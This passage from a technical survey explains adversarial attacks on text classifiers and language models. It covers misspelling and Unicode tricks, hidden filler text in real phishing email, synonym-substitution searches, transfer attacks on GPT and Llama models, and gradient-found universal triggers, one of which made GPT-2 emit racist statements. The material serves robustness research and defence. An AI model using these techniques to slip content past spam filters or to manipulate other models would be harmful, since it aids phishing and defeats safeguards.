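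Pruthi and colleagues built a stronger defence, a separate model that restores the words before BERT receives them. It predicts each word from the surrounding words, the word's first and last letters, and its inner letters regardless of order, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change its prediction. When it can't recognise a word, it can fall back on a second recogniser trained on more text or output a neutral word such as "a". The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews when the attacker could use any permitted kind of edit.

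| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell-checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser with a second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recogniser with a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The recogniser with a neutral word was the most robust, even though it got more words wrong than the version with a second recogniser (10.6% against 6.9%). Pruthi and colleagues explain this by counting how many different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling a word. Each new output is another chance to fool BERT, and a fixed neutral word reduces their number. But it also discards information. In a paraphrase-detection test, this version lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it changed correctly spelled names.

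Standard Unicode normalisation merges different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored as one code point or as "e" plus an accent. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", because they are different letters, or remove zero-width spaces, so a defender has to add rules for both. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of characters that people may confuse, but Boucher and colleagues still call a complete mapping a daunting task, since the standard had 143,859 characters when they wrote.

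Such rules have few drawbacks in a filter that handles only English, but they can damage multilingual text. Turning every Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one would corrupt ordinary Russian, and Persian spelling uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, inside common words. Text that mixes Arabic and English may need its direction controls. To handle these controls, Boucher and colleagues suggest putting the stored characters into the order in which they appear on screen, which defeats the attack and keeps the text readable.

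Another, more general defence draws the text as an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. In tests on a translation model, it stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks and most of the look-alike ones. However, the software sometimes misread normal text, which lowered the model's translation score on that text by 6.2%.

Defences against typing errors don't transfer easily between languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most attacks using such errors were designed for alphabetic languages and that researchers have tested them too little on Japanese. People usually type Japanese by entering sounds, which software converts into characters. A slip can therefore produce a real word that sounds like the intended one, and a check for unknown words would miss it.

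*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a way to detect altered text without restoring it. Tokenizers split ciphers and other unusual encodings into many short tokens, so a filter can calculate the average number of characters per token and block texts that fall below a limit. In the Gemma example, changing the capitals lowers the word's average from six to two. But one misspelled word would barely change the average of a long email, so this defence suits heavily disguised text better than the small edits in DeepWordBug or TextBugger. A limit based on English text might also block ordinary text in languages that the tokenizer splits into short pieces.

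### Hidden text in real email

Spammers were using invisible characters before researchers wrote papers about them. Boucher and colleagues mention a 2018 discussion among developers of the SpamAssassin filter about zero-width characters in extortion emails. In the same year, according to *Fall of Giants*, the security company Avanan found phishing emails that used zero-width characters in their links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 protection.

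The largest recent case uses hidden words instead of hidden characters. In July 2026, Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* reported more than a million phishing emails since April that promised shoppers rewards or gift cards and contained text the recipient could not see. This text included random stories, conversation and project notes, with harmless words such as "puppy" and "book" to outweigh words like "rewards" and "expires". Some emails also had hidden text in the middle of a suspicious phrase, which breaks up the phrase for a filter but not for a reader. Spammers were already adding innocent words in 2004, as Dalvi and colleagues described. Hiding the words lets a spammer add hundreds without spoiling the message, and Barracuda says that generative AI makes it easy to write different filler for every email.

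Barracuda, which sells email protection, counted emails that it had detected. It did not report how many got past a filter or whether the hidden text helped them do so. The million detections therefore show that attackers think the method is worth using, but its success rate is unknown. In Graham-Cumming's test, padding with random words almost never worked, which is a reason not to assume that filler succeeds just because it is common.

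In September 2026, the Yemeni news site المنتصف نت (2026) reported in *تقنية "التهريب النصي" الخفية* that spammers had adopted "text smuggling", which attackers had earlier used to hide malicious instructions in attacks on AI systems. The article does not measure how often the method gets past filters.

Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*, a Russian news account of the Barracuda findings, says that ordinary email gateways learned long ago to expose hidden text, while most AI-based tools treat all the text in an email alike. Barracuda recommends comparing what the recipient will see with the underlying source. Hidden text can also help identify unwanted email. In more than a year of data beginning in March 2024, Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* found hidden content far more often in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail.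 Some legitimate emails also contain hidden text, so a filter that blocked every message with it would lose some real mail.

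## Replacing words with near-synonyms

Spell-checkers don't change correctly spelled words, so most of TextBugger's whole-word replacements got past one. Many attacks use only such replacements and try to keep the meaning of the text. The attacker needs a source of near-synonyms, a way to reject bad ones, and a search that finds a damaging combination without too many queries.

### The standard attack, step by step

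*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which most later work uses as a baseline. It is a score-based attack with four steps.

1. **Rank the words.** For a text x with correct label y, the attack deletes each word in turn, queries the target again and computes I(i) = P(y given x) − P(y given x without word i). A large value means that the model relied on word i. The attack then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
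2. **Draw candidates.** For the highest-ranked word, it takes up to 50 of the nearest words in an embedding table. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.)
3. **Filter them.** A candidate must have the same part of speech as the original word. The new sentence must also score above a similarity threshold on the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns whole sentences into embeddings.
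4. **Substitute.** The attack queries the target with each surviving candidate. If any of them change the label, it keeps the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers P(y) the most and moves on to the next word.

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also increases I(i) by the rise in the new label's probability. With only two labels, this doubles the word's score but doesn't change how the words are ranked.

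Take an invented review, "A slow but deeply moving film", to which a classifier gives a 0.91 probability of being positive. The first step might produce these numbers:

| Deleted word | Probability of positive | I(i) |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| deeply | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| but | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.96 | −0.05 |

"A" and "but" are stop words, so they leave the list. The attack starts with "moving" and then goes on to "deeply".

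| Word | Candidate | Filters | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving | emotion | fails: part of speech | not tried |
| moving | mobile | fails: sentence similarity | not tried |
| moving | touching | passes | 0.86 |
| moving | stirring | passes | 0.74 |
| moving | affecting | passes | 0.62 |
| deeply | severely | passes, with "affecting" kept | 0.31 |
| deeply | profoundly | passes, with "affecting" kept | 0.46 |

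Both candidates for "deeply" change the label. "Severely" lowers the probability further, but the attack uses "profoundly" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The result is "A slow but profoundly affecting film". The attack took 12 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and five for the candidates.

Attacking a longer text takes more queries. Ranking 20 words takes 20 queries, and trying 50 candidates at each of three positions takes another 150, for a total of about 170. Jin and colleagues measured an average of 166 queries against BERT on film-review sentences averaging 20 words. The estimate is this close partly by chance, since the filters remove some candidates and harder texts need changes at more than three positions. On news articles averaging 885 words, the attack needed 4,403 queries.

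Ranking the words is worth the extra work. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in a random order, BERT still classified 68.3% of the film-review sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% when the attack used the ranking. DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that misspells words, was also more effective with a ranking than with a random order.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source of synonyms is a thesaurus. PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. It first finds the most damaging synonym for every word, then ranks the words by both their importance and the damage that synonym does. This avoids wasting effort on important words that have no useful synonym, but the attack has to test candidates at every position. WordNet also lists few synonyms for many words, and a listed synonym may belong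 to the wrong sense.

Embedding tables supply more candidates, but ordinary ones often supply antonyms too. Counter-fitting reduces this problem by adjusting existing embeddings to bring known synonyms closer together and push known antonyms apart. TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, as does the earlier genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018).

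A table of this kind has one entry per word, regardless of what the word means in a particular sentence. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a man "shows" ransom money to another, and TextFooler changes the verb to "testify". Alzantot and colleagues used a language model to discard candidates that did not suit the surrounding words. TextFooler relies on its sentence-similarity filter, which weakens the attack but improves the replacements. BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences fell to 11.5% with the filter and 6.2% without it. For "expressive", the attack chose "affective" with the filter and "diction" without it.

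A masked language model can take context into account when it proposes substitutes, because it is trained to predict hidden words from the rest of the sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one such model, the original BERT, to attack classifiers fine-tuned from BERT. The attack leaves the target word visible while generating candidates. If it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", the model might suggest "dog", which is just as fluent but changes the meaning. With "cat" visible, the suggestions tend to stay closer in meaning, and a single pass through the model gives candidates for every position. For a word that the tokenizer splits, the attack builds combinations of suggested pieces and favors those the language model scores as most natural.

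BAE and CLARE, two other attacks from 2020, hide the word and use the model to fill the gap. Both can also insert words, and CLARE can merge two neighbouring words into one.

In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) ran several attacks on the same sentences, so replacements from different sources can be compared directly. One review mentions "melodrama", "sorrow" and "tears". BAE changed these to "shame", "humor" and "greed", which fit the list grammatically but mean something else. A2T, which uses counter-fitted embeddings, kept "melodrama" and changed the other two to "bereavement" and "sobs", which are closer in meaning but stiffer.

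A masked language model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, since both usually fit the same gap. For sentiment analysis, BERT-Attack therefore uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms. The BERT-Attack paper acknowledges that antonyms and unrelated words still sometimes get through. In later studies, human judges found that many substitutes in published attacks were not synonyms.

### Greedy, genetic and swarm searches

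TextFooler and BERT-Attack search greedily. They rank the words by importance once, replace them in that order and never undo a replacement. After "affecting" has replaced "moving", "deeply" may matter more or less to the model's prediction than before, but the attack keeps the old ranking. A greedy search can also miss two replacements that fool the model only when made together.

Genetic algorithms explore more combinations. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered versions of the text. In each round, it favours versions that the target model is closer to misclassifying, combines pairs of them by taking each word from one or the other, and then replaces one more word in each result. Particle swarm search, which Zang and colleagues applied to text in 2020, also keeps many versions at once. Each version changes by copying some words from its own best form so far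 and some from the best version the swarm has found. Zang and colleagues took their candidate replacements from HowNet, a database that describes each word by a set of basic units of meaning.

Alzantot and colleagues argued that keeping a population helps a genetic attack succeed with fewer changes, but comparisons with TextFooler are mixed. Li, Ma and colleagues reported that, against BERT on IMDB film reviews, the genetic attack changed 4.9% of the words and TextFooler changed 6.1%. But BERT still classified 45.7% of the reviews correctly after the genetic attack, compared with 13.6% after TextFooler. An attack that succeeds only on easy texts will usually need few changes, so the genetic attack's lower figure may not reflect a better search. Its result also came from only 50 reviews. When Jin and colleagues compared the two attacks on an LSTM, both succeeded on nearly all attempts, and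 the genetic attack changed almost three times as many words (14.7% against 5.1%).

The attacks differ much more clearly in the number of queries and the time they need. On the IMDB reviews, the genetic attack averaged 6,493 queries, TextFooler 1,134 and BERT-Attack 454. The genetic attack took 43 minutes per review, TextFooler 42 seconds and BERT-Attack 16 seconds.

### The original results on BERT

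The table shows results for TextFooler and BERT-Attack against BERT classifiers. They come from the comparison by Li, Ma and colleagues, except those for film-review sentences, which come from Jin and colleagues. Each cell for an attack gives BERT's accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed and the average number of queries. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks changed only the second sentence of each pair.

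| Dataset | Accuracy before | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5%; 16.7% of words; 166 queries | not tested |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6%; 6.1%; 1,134 | 11.4%; 4.4%; 454 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 95.6% | 6.6%; 12.8%; 743 | 5.1%; 4.1%; 273 |
| News topics (AG) | 94.2% | 12.5%; 22.0%; 357 | 10.6%; 15.4%; 213 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3%; 11.7%; 4,403 | 15.5%; 1.1%; 1,558 |
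| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0%; 18.5%; 60 | 7.4%; 12.4%; 16 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 85.1% | 9.6%; 15.2%; 78 | 7.9%; 8.8%; 19 |

The attack success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack. On IMDB, TextFooler's rate is (90.9 − 13.6) / 90.9, or 85%.

BERT-Attack uses fewer queries partly because it stops at the first candidate that changes the label, whereas TextFooler tries every candidate for a word and picks the most similar one that does. TextFooler did better on SNLI, where the second sentence in each pair averages eight words. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that choosing replacements from context works less well on very short texts, and they recommend combining it with synonym lists.

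Accuracy stayed higher on the fake-news dataset than on the others. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label real articles as fake but much harder to make it label fake articles as real. The attack's average success rate over both kinds of article therefore overstates how much it would help someone spread fake news.

These results were striking in 2019 and 2020, when BERT was among the best models available. BERT had about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Some of the successes were doubtful even then, because human accuracy on the MNLI pairs fell from 90% to 70% after BERT-Attack altered them.

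### When only the label is visible

Without probabilities, neither the ranking nor the greedy step works, so hard-label attacks often start from a heavily altered text that the target already gets wrong and work back towards the original.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, state the problem as

maximise Sim(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

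where Sim measures how similar the two texts are in meaning. The target's answer now appears only in the condition. The attacker can compute the similarity on their own machine, so they have a number to improve even though the target returns only a label.

The attack has three stages:

1. It replaces words with random near-synonyms until the label changes or it has replaced 30% of the words. The candidates come from the same counter-fitted embeddings as TextFooler's.
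2. It tests restoring each original word separately and discards any restoration that brings the correct label back. It then restores the remaining words one by one, starting with those that help similarity most, and stops before the label would change back.
3. A genetic algorithm improves what is left. It looks for better synonyms at the altered positions and combines versions of the text, but keeps only versions that the target still gets wrong. This can continue for 100 rounds.

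Suppose the random stage turns the invented review into "A tardy but severely affecting film", which the classifier labels negative. (The 30% limit would not allow three changes in so short a text, but three make the method easier to follow.) Restoring "slow" leaves the label negative, so the attack restores it. Restoring "deeply" or "moving" makes the label positive, so both replacements stay. The attack then tries other synonyms in place of "severely" and chooses "profoundly", which keeps the label negative and makes the sentence more similar to the original. The result is the same text that the score-based attack produced, reached without using the classifier's probabilities.

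The attack can need many more queries to achieve this, though. If six words remain altered, it may test the original word and up to 50 synonyms at each position, using about 300 queries before the genetic algorithm completes one round.

Later hard-label attacks mostly try to use fewer queries. SSPAttack and HQA-Attack focus on restoring original words and choosing good replacements for the rest. LeapAttack and TextHoaxer treat the replacements as movements in embedding space and estimate which direction leads closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. TextHacker records which edits changed the label and uses this history to judge which words matter. LimeAttack and VIWHard instead try to recover the ranking of words by importance that a score-based attacker would have. LimeAttack estimates each word's importance with a simple local approximation of the target, and VIWHard trains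 a separate model to recognise important words without querying the target.

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, combined these attacks. They observed that different attacks succeed on different texts, so running three in sequence can succeed on some texts where the first attack fails. OASIS tested sequences drawn from seven attacks on 100 film-review sentences, with BERT as the target. It chose HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker, and used that order against every other target. The three attacks shared a budget of 1,000 queries per text and could change at most 10% of the words. The altered text needed a similarity score of at least 0.9.

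The sequence usually beat the best single attack by only a few percentage points, but which single attack was best varied a great deal. One target was Qwen2.5, a large language model from Alibaba. When Chen, Xiao and Liang trained it further for classification, HQA-Attack succeeded on 37.5% of short film-review sentences and LimeAttack on 22.9%. When they only prompted the model to classify the sentences, HQA-Attack succeeded on 18.5% and LimeAttack on 47.2%. The fixed sequence succeeded on 42.0% with the further-trained model and 48.7% with the prompted one. A tester who runs only one hard-label attack could therefore badly overestimate a model's robustness.

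The evidence that the sequence matters is weaker. Only 210 sequences of three attacks are possible, and the search examined populations of 30 for up to ten rounds, so it may have saved little over trying them all. Chen, Xiao and Liang also compared OASIS with a sequence of the three attacks that had scored best individually, starting with HQA-Attack. That sequence succeeded on 49.5% of questions from the Yahoo dataset, but HQA-Attack alone had scored 55.8% on the same data and model. Adding two attacks after HQA-Attack should not have lowered the result unless the sequence gave HQA-Attack fewer queries.

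### Transfer from several substitute models

An attacker who can query the target model only a few times has to develop most of the attack on substitute models, but texts altered to fool a single substitute often fail on the target. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one model and tested them on two others, which still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. For SNLI sentence pairs the range was 49% to 68%, so transfer depends heavily on the task.

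Using several different substitutes gives the attacker a better chance of finding a weakness that the target shares. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, use four. When the target is BERT, the substitutes are two of its relatives, ALBERT and RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The attack adds up how far each substitute favours the correct label over the next most likely one:

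δ(x) = Σₙ wₙ · (Pₙ(y given x) − the highest Pₙ of any other label)

Here Pₙ is the probability from substitute n, and wₙ is the weight that the attack gives to it. The attacker tries to make δ as low as possible. Nobody knows in advance which substitute most resembles the target, so the attack draws many random sets of weights and selects four that differ from one another. It produces candidate texts for each set:

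1. It ranks the words by deleting them, as TextFooler does, but measures the effect on δ instead of on the target's probability.
2. It replaces words until the text is further from the original than the final limit allows (a distance of 0.20, where the limit is 0.15).
3. It restores the original words that matter least until the text is back within the limit.

Going too far and then coming back lets the attack correct mistakes in the ranking. It repeats the procedure ten times for each set of weights, which gives up to 40 candidates. It then tests each candidate by swapping a few of its replacements for close synonyms. If these small changes spoil the effect on the substitute models, the text probably depends on a quirk of those models and will not transfer. The attack sends the ten best candidates to the target and counts as successful if any of them works.

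On IMDB reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded 99.1% of the time against BERT, while the best rival, limited to 100 queries, succeeded 45.4% of the time. On the shorter film-review sentences the gap was much smaller, 70.2% against 63.1%. Part of the gap on long texts comes from the query budget Liu and colleagues set. TextFooler succeeded only 7.1% of the time on IMDB, but the reviews average 215 words, so 100 queries are too few for it to finish ranking the words in a typical review. In its original test, it used an average of 1,134 queries and succeeded 85% of the time. The comparison shows that an attacker with very few queries should prefer a transfer attack, but not that SEP-Attack searches better than TextFooler when queries are plentiful.

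SEP-Attack also worked against commercial sentiment services. On 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba Cloud, compared with 59.8% for the best competing attack, and 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud, compared with 37.1%.

### Older encoders and large language models

Many attack papers from 2025 and 2026 still target BERT and related encoders, which turn a text into embeddings that a small final layer classifies. Companies still use these models as cheap filters, so the results have practical value, but they may not apply to large language models. OASIS and SEP-Attack each tested both kinds of model on the same two datasets, and the table gives their success rates.

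| Attack | Target | Kind of target | Yelp reviews | AG news | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | DistilBERT | older encoder | 75.1% | 36.8% | up to 1,000 |
| OASIS | Qwen2.5, trained further | large language model | 64.2% | 41.2% | up to 1,000 |
| OASIS | Qwen2.5, prompted | large language model | 40.1% | 60.4% | up to 1,000 |
| SEP-Attack | BERT | older encoder | 93.0% | 58.8% | up to 10 |
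| SEP-Attack | Llama-3-8B | large language model | 65.0% | 38.7% | up to 10 |
| SEP-Attack | Mistral-7B | large language model | 72.9% | 41.6% | up to 10 |
| SEP-Attack | GPT-3.5 | large language model | 64.4% | 32.3% | up to 10 |

(One of Liu and colleagues' tables gives 99.1% for BERT on Yelp, but three others give 93.0%.)

The large language models resisted SEP-Attack better than BERT did, although texts built using four much smaller models still fooled them often. The OASIS results are less consistent. Qwen2.5 was harder to fool than DistilBERT on reviews but easier on news, especially when it was given only a prompt. One possible reason is that a news story can plausibly belong to two topics, and a model that wasn't trained on the dataset has to guess how the dataset separates them, so a small change in wording could change its answer. The two attacks allowed different amounts of change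 to the text, so the table can't be used to judge which is stronger.

Singh and colleagues tested their attack, GAversary, only on older models. It is a genetic algorithm that uses the words around a gap to find replacements, with no limits on their part of speech or meaning. Against BERT on film-review sentences, GAversary lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5% with an average of 133 queries, while BAE lowered it to 36.5% with 63 queries. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words and BAE 13.7%. Singh and colleagues did not compare GAversary with TextFooler, which in 2019 had reduced BERT's accuracy on the same dataset to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. The gap was wider on AG News, where accuracy was 73.2% after GAversary and 12.5% after TextFooler. The comparison is rough because the two papers attacked different copies of BERT, but it provides no evidence that evolutionary search has overtaken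 TextFooler's older greedy method.

In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a small network on top of BERT to propose replacements. The network receives a reward whenever a replacement lowers the target's probability for the correct label. During an attack, it proposes up to 40 candidates at each of three positions. On SNLI, the attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 2.0% with an average of 13 queries, compared with 60 queries for TextFooler. On the two versions of MNLI, accuracy fell below 1% with 15 or 16 queries.

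Thirteen queries are very few. Ranking the words in an eight-word sentence takes about nine of them, so the attack usually succeeded within the first few candidates. But the count leaves out training, when the attacker queried the same kind of classifier many times and saw its probabilities. Someone auditing their own model might be able to do this, but a spammer rarely could. The replacements also don't have to be synonyms. In the final version for these tasks, the reward didn't depend on meaning, and one of the paper's examples changes the full stop after "people" to a "g". Chen, Zhang and colleagues list the lack of a grammar check as a limitation. Their result shows how fragile the classifier is, but it isn't directly comparable with results for attacks that must use near-synonyms.

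The newest large language model among these classification targets is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked it and the older GPT-4o in a realistic setting where the attacker sees only the model's answer. Their attack, TDOA, is designed for models that may give several labels or invent one, such as "happy" when the permitted label is "joy". It first has the target label 50 texts, sorts those texts and labels into three broad groups, such as positive and negative emotions, and trains a substitute model to predict the group. It then replaces words with synonyms to push each text towards the group furthest from its meaning, and sends the result to the target.

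| Target | Dataset | One query | Five queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Emotion (six emotions) | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | SST-5 (five grades of sentiment) | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Emotion | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | SST-5 | 50.8% | 80.7% |

The 50 preparatory queries count toward the query budget, although the attacker makes them only once. The attack also worked on older encoders that can give a text several labels. With one query per text, it removed an average of 29% to 53% of the original labels, depending on the model and dataset.

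The success rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 probably overstate the damage. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's answer changes, whether or not the first answer was correct. On SST-5, a change from "positive" to "very positive" is enough, though people might also disagree about that distinction. Some answers may also have changed by chance, and five attempts make this more likely. If a harmless rewording changed the model's answer one time in ten, at least one of five rewordings would change it 41% of the time. A tester can measure this by sending the model five harmless rewordings of each text and counting how often at least one answer changes.

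## Using gradients to choose tokens

The attacks in the previous section need to query a model to test each replacement. An attacker who has the weights can instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. Papernot and colleagues used such gradients in 2016 to pick words for their film reviews. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a method that most later white-box attacks build on.

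### Estimating the effect of a swap

If a smooth function has gradient g at some point, a small move d changes its value by about d · g. Replacing token a with token b at position i moves the embedding at that position from e_a to e_b. The loss J therefore changes by about

(e_b − e_a) · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of J with respect to the embedding at position i. The attacker computes this number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the largest.

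Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the gradient at one position is (0.4, −0.2), and the current token a has the embedding (1, 0).

| Candidate | e_b − e_a | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 |
| (2, −1) | (1, −1) | 0.4 + 0.2 = +0.6 |

The attacker wants a higher loss and so chooses the second candidate.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position, which can then be multiplied by each possible substitution to estimate its effect on the loss. Testing every single-character substitution directly in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 forward passes.

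Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that reads text character by character. They used beam search, keeping the ten most promising altered versions of a text at each step, and changed at most 10% of its characters. The attack made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

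Successful word substitutions were much harder to find. Against a film-review classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed at most two words per review and required each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They found adversarial examples for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Papernot and colleagues, who placed almost no restrictions on replacements, had succeeded on every review. Gradients make the search faster, but the search can't find a good replacement if the perturbation set doesn't contain one.

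### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, and real losses curve. In the example above, suppose that moving the embedding by (u, v) actually changes the loss by

0.4u − 0.2v − 0.5(u² + v²)

For a tiny move of (0.1, −0.1), the estimate is 0.06 and the true change is 0.05. For the full jump to the second candidate, the estimate is +0.6 but the true change is −0.4, so the swap helps the model. Tokens are usually far apart, so an attacker nearly always has to jump far. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) allowed only the ten nearest neighbours of each word as replacements, partly to preserve meaning and partly because the estimate is more reliable over short distances.

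Making several swaps at once can also fail, because the attacker estimates each swap's effect as if the rest of the text stayed the same. In "a truly great film", changing "truly" to "hardly" makes the review negative, and so does changing "great" to "awful". But making both changes gives "a hardly awful film", which is faintly positive. HotFlip's beam search avoids much of this problem by recomputing the gradient after every change.

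Ebrahimi and colleagues skipped that step when they generated adversarial examples for training, because it was faster to apply all the changes after one gradient computation. Training on these examples lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. The researchers attribute much of the remaining vulnerability to the stronger beam search they used at test time.

Later attacks use the gradient only to shortlist tokens. They put each one into the text, run the model and keep the token with the best actual loss. In the curved example, a single forward pass would show that the second candidate is a mistake.

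### One trigger for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this combination to find a universal adversarial trigger, a short sequence of tokens that causes the same error on almost any input. Unlike a backdoor trigger, it works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

For a target label ỹ, the attacker looks for the trigger t that minimises

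the average over inputs x of J(ỹ, f(t; x))

where "t; x" means the trigger followed by the input. The search starts with a meaningless trigger, such as "the the the", and places it in front of a batch of texts. It averages the gradient over the batch, shortlists perhaps 20 tokens for each position, and uses real losses to choose among them. It then repeats the process with new batches. The attacker does all this in advance, so using the finished trigger takes no access to the model beyond submitting a text.

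Wallace and colleagues attacked models on SNLI's sentence pairs by adding a single word before the second sentence. They used two models to search for words and kept a third for testing. Each of the five best words lowered all three models' accuracy on pairs labelled "entailment" from about 90% to below 2%. Accuracy on "contradiction" pairs fell by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

The successful triggers were mostly words that the people who wrote SNLI's sentences had used far more often in contradictions. The models had learned to treat such a word as a sign of contradiction whatever the other sentence contained. The most damaging word was a negative one, which could change what a reader takes the sentence to mean, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers. But a noun with no negative meaning did nearly as much damage, so this can't explain all of the errors.

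For question answering, Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer, fixed it inside the trigger and optimised the tokens around it. They placed the trigger in front of SQuAD paragraphs and counted a success only if the model returned exactly the false answer. The attack succeeded on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 32% of "why" questions. When they cut each question down to its question word, the success rate rose to 96–100%. The model apparently selected a phrase of the right type, such as a name for "who", and made little use of the rest of the question.

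The triggers' success on three other question-answering models ranged from 4% to 50%. Removing tokens from the "why" trigger made it less effective on the original model but raised its success on one of the others from 49.7% to 72.9%, so the full trigger was evidently overfitted to the original model.

The last target was GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues optimised six tokens to make its output resemble 30 racist statements they wrote. Of 100 samples from the smallest version, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. The same six tokens produced such statements 58% of the time in a version three times as large. Text generation has no correct label, so this result is closer to a jailbreak than to a classification error.

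Most of these triggers were nonsense that a reader or a simple filter could spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that still worked but looked natural to people. The problem remains, since *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) again looks for sensible triggers for sentiment analysis. Because a trigger must suit every input, it can't refer to anything in particular, so even a grammatical one may look out of place.

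### Optimising a distribution over tokens

HotFlip and its successors move from one real text to another during the search. Another approach lets the input vary continuously during the search and converts it to text at the end. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) does this with GBDA, which searches for a probability distribution over texts.

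The attack keeps a table Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. At each position, the model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by that row's probabilities. This input varies continuously with Θ, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust Θ.

However, the average embedding of a mixture can misrepresent the tokens in it. In the earlier example, an equal mixture of (0, 1) and (2, −1) has the embedding (1, 0), the same as the original token's. The model would treat the text as unchanged, although any text drawn from the mixture would contain one of the two replacements.

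GBDA reduces this problem with the Gumbel-softmax, which approximates random sampling but still allows gradients. It adds random noise to each score, divides by a temperature T and then applies the softmax. If two tokens have equal scores and the noise adds 1 more to the first than to the second, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1. At T = 0.1 they are 0.99995 and 0.00005, which is close to selecting a single token.

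The attack minimises the sum of three terms:

margin loss + λ₁ · (unlikelihood of the text) + λ₂ · (distance in meaning from the original)

The margin loss reaches zero once some wrong label outscores the correct one by a chosen amount. The second term measures fluency with a language model, and the third measures similarity in meaning with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in context. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two terms count. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attack samples token sequences from the distribution until the model misclassifies one.

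The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack. In the transfer version, Guo and colleagues optimised Θ on GPT-2 and then sent samples to BERT, using only BERT's labels to decide when to stop.

| Dataset | No attack | BERT-Attack | GBDA, white-box | GBDA, transfer from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG) | 95.1% | 10.6% | 2.5% | 8.8%, 107 queries |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.0% | 11.4% | 3.0% | 8.5%, 116 queries |
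| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.3% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 2.6%, 43 queries |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 84.6% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 2.3%, 37 queries |

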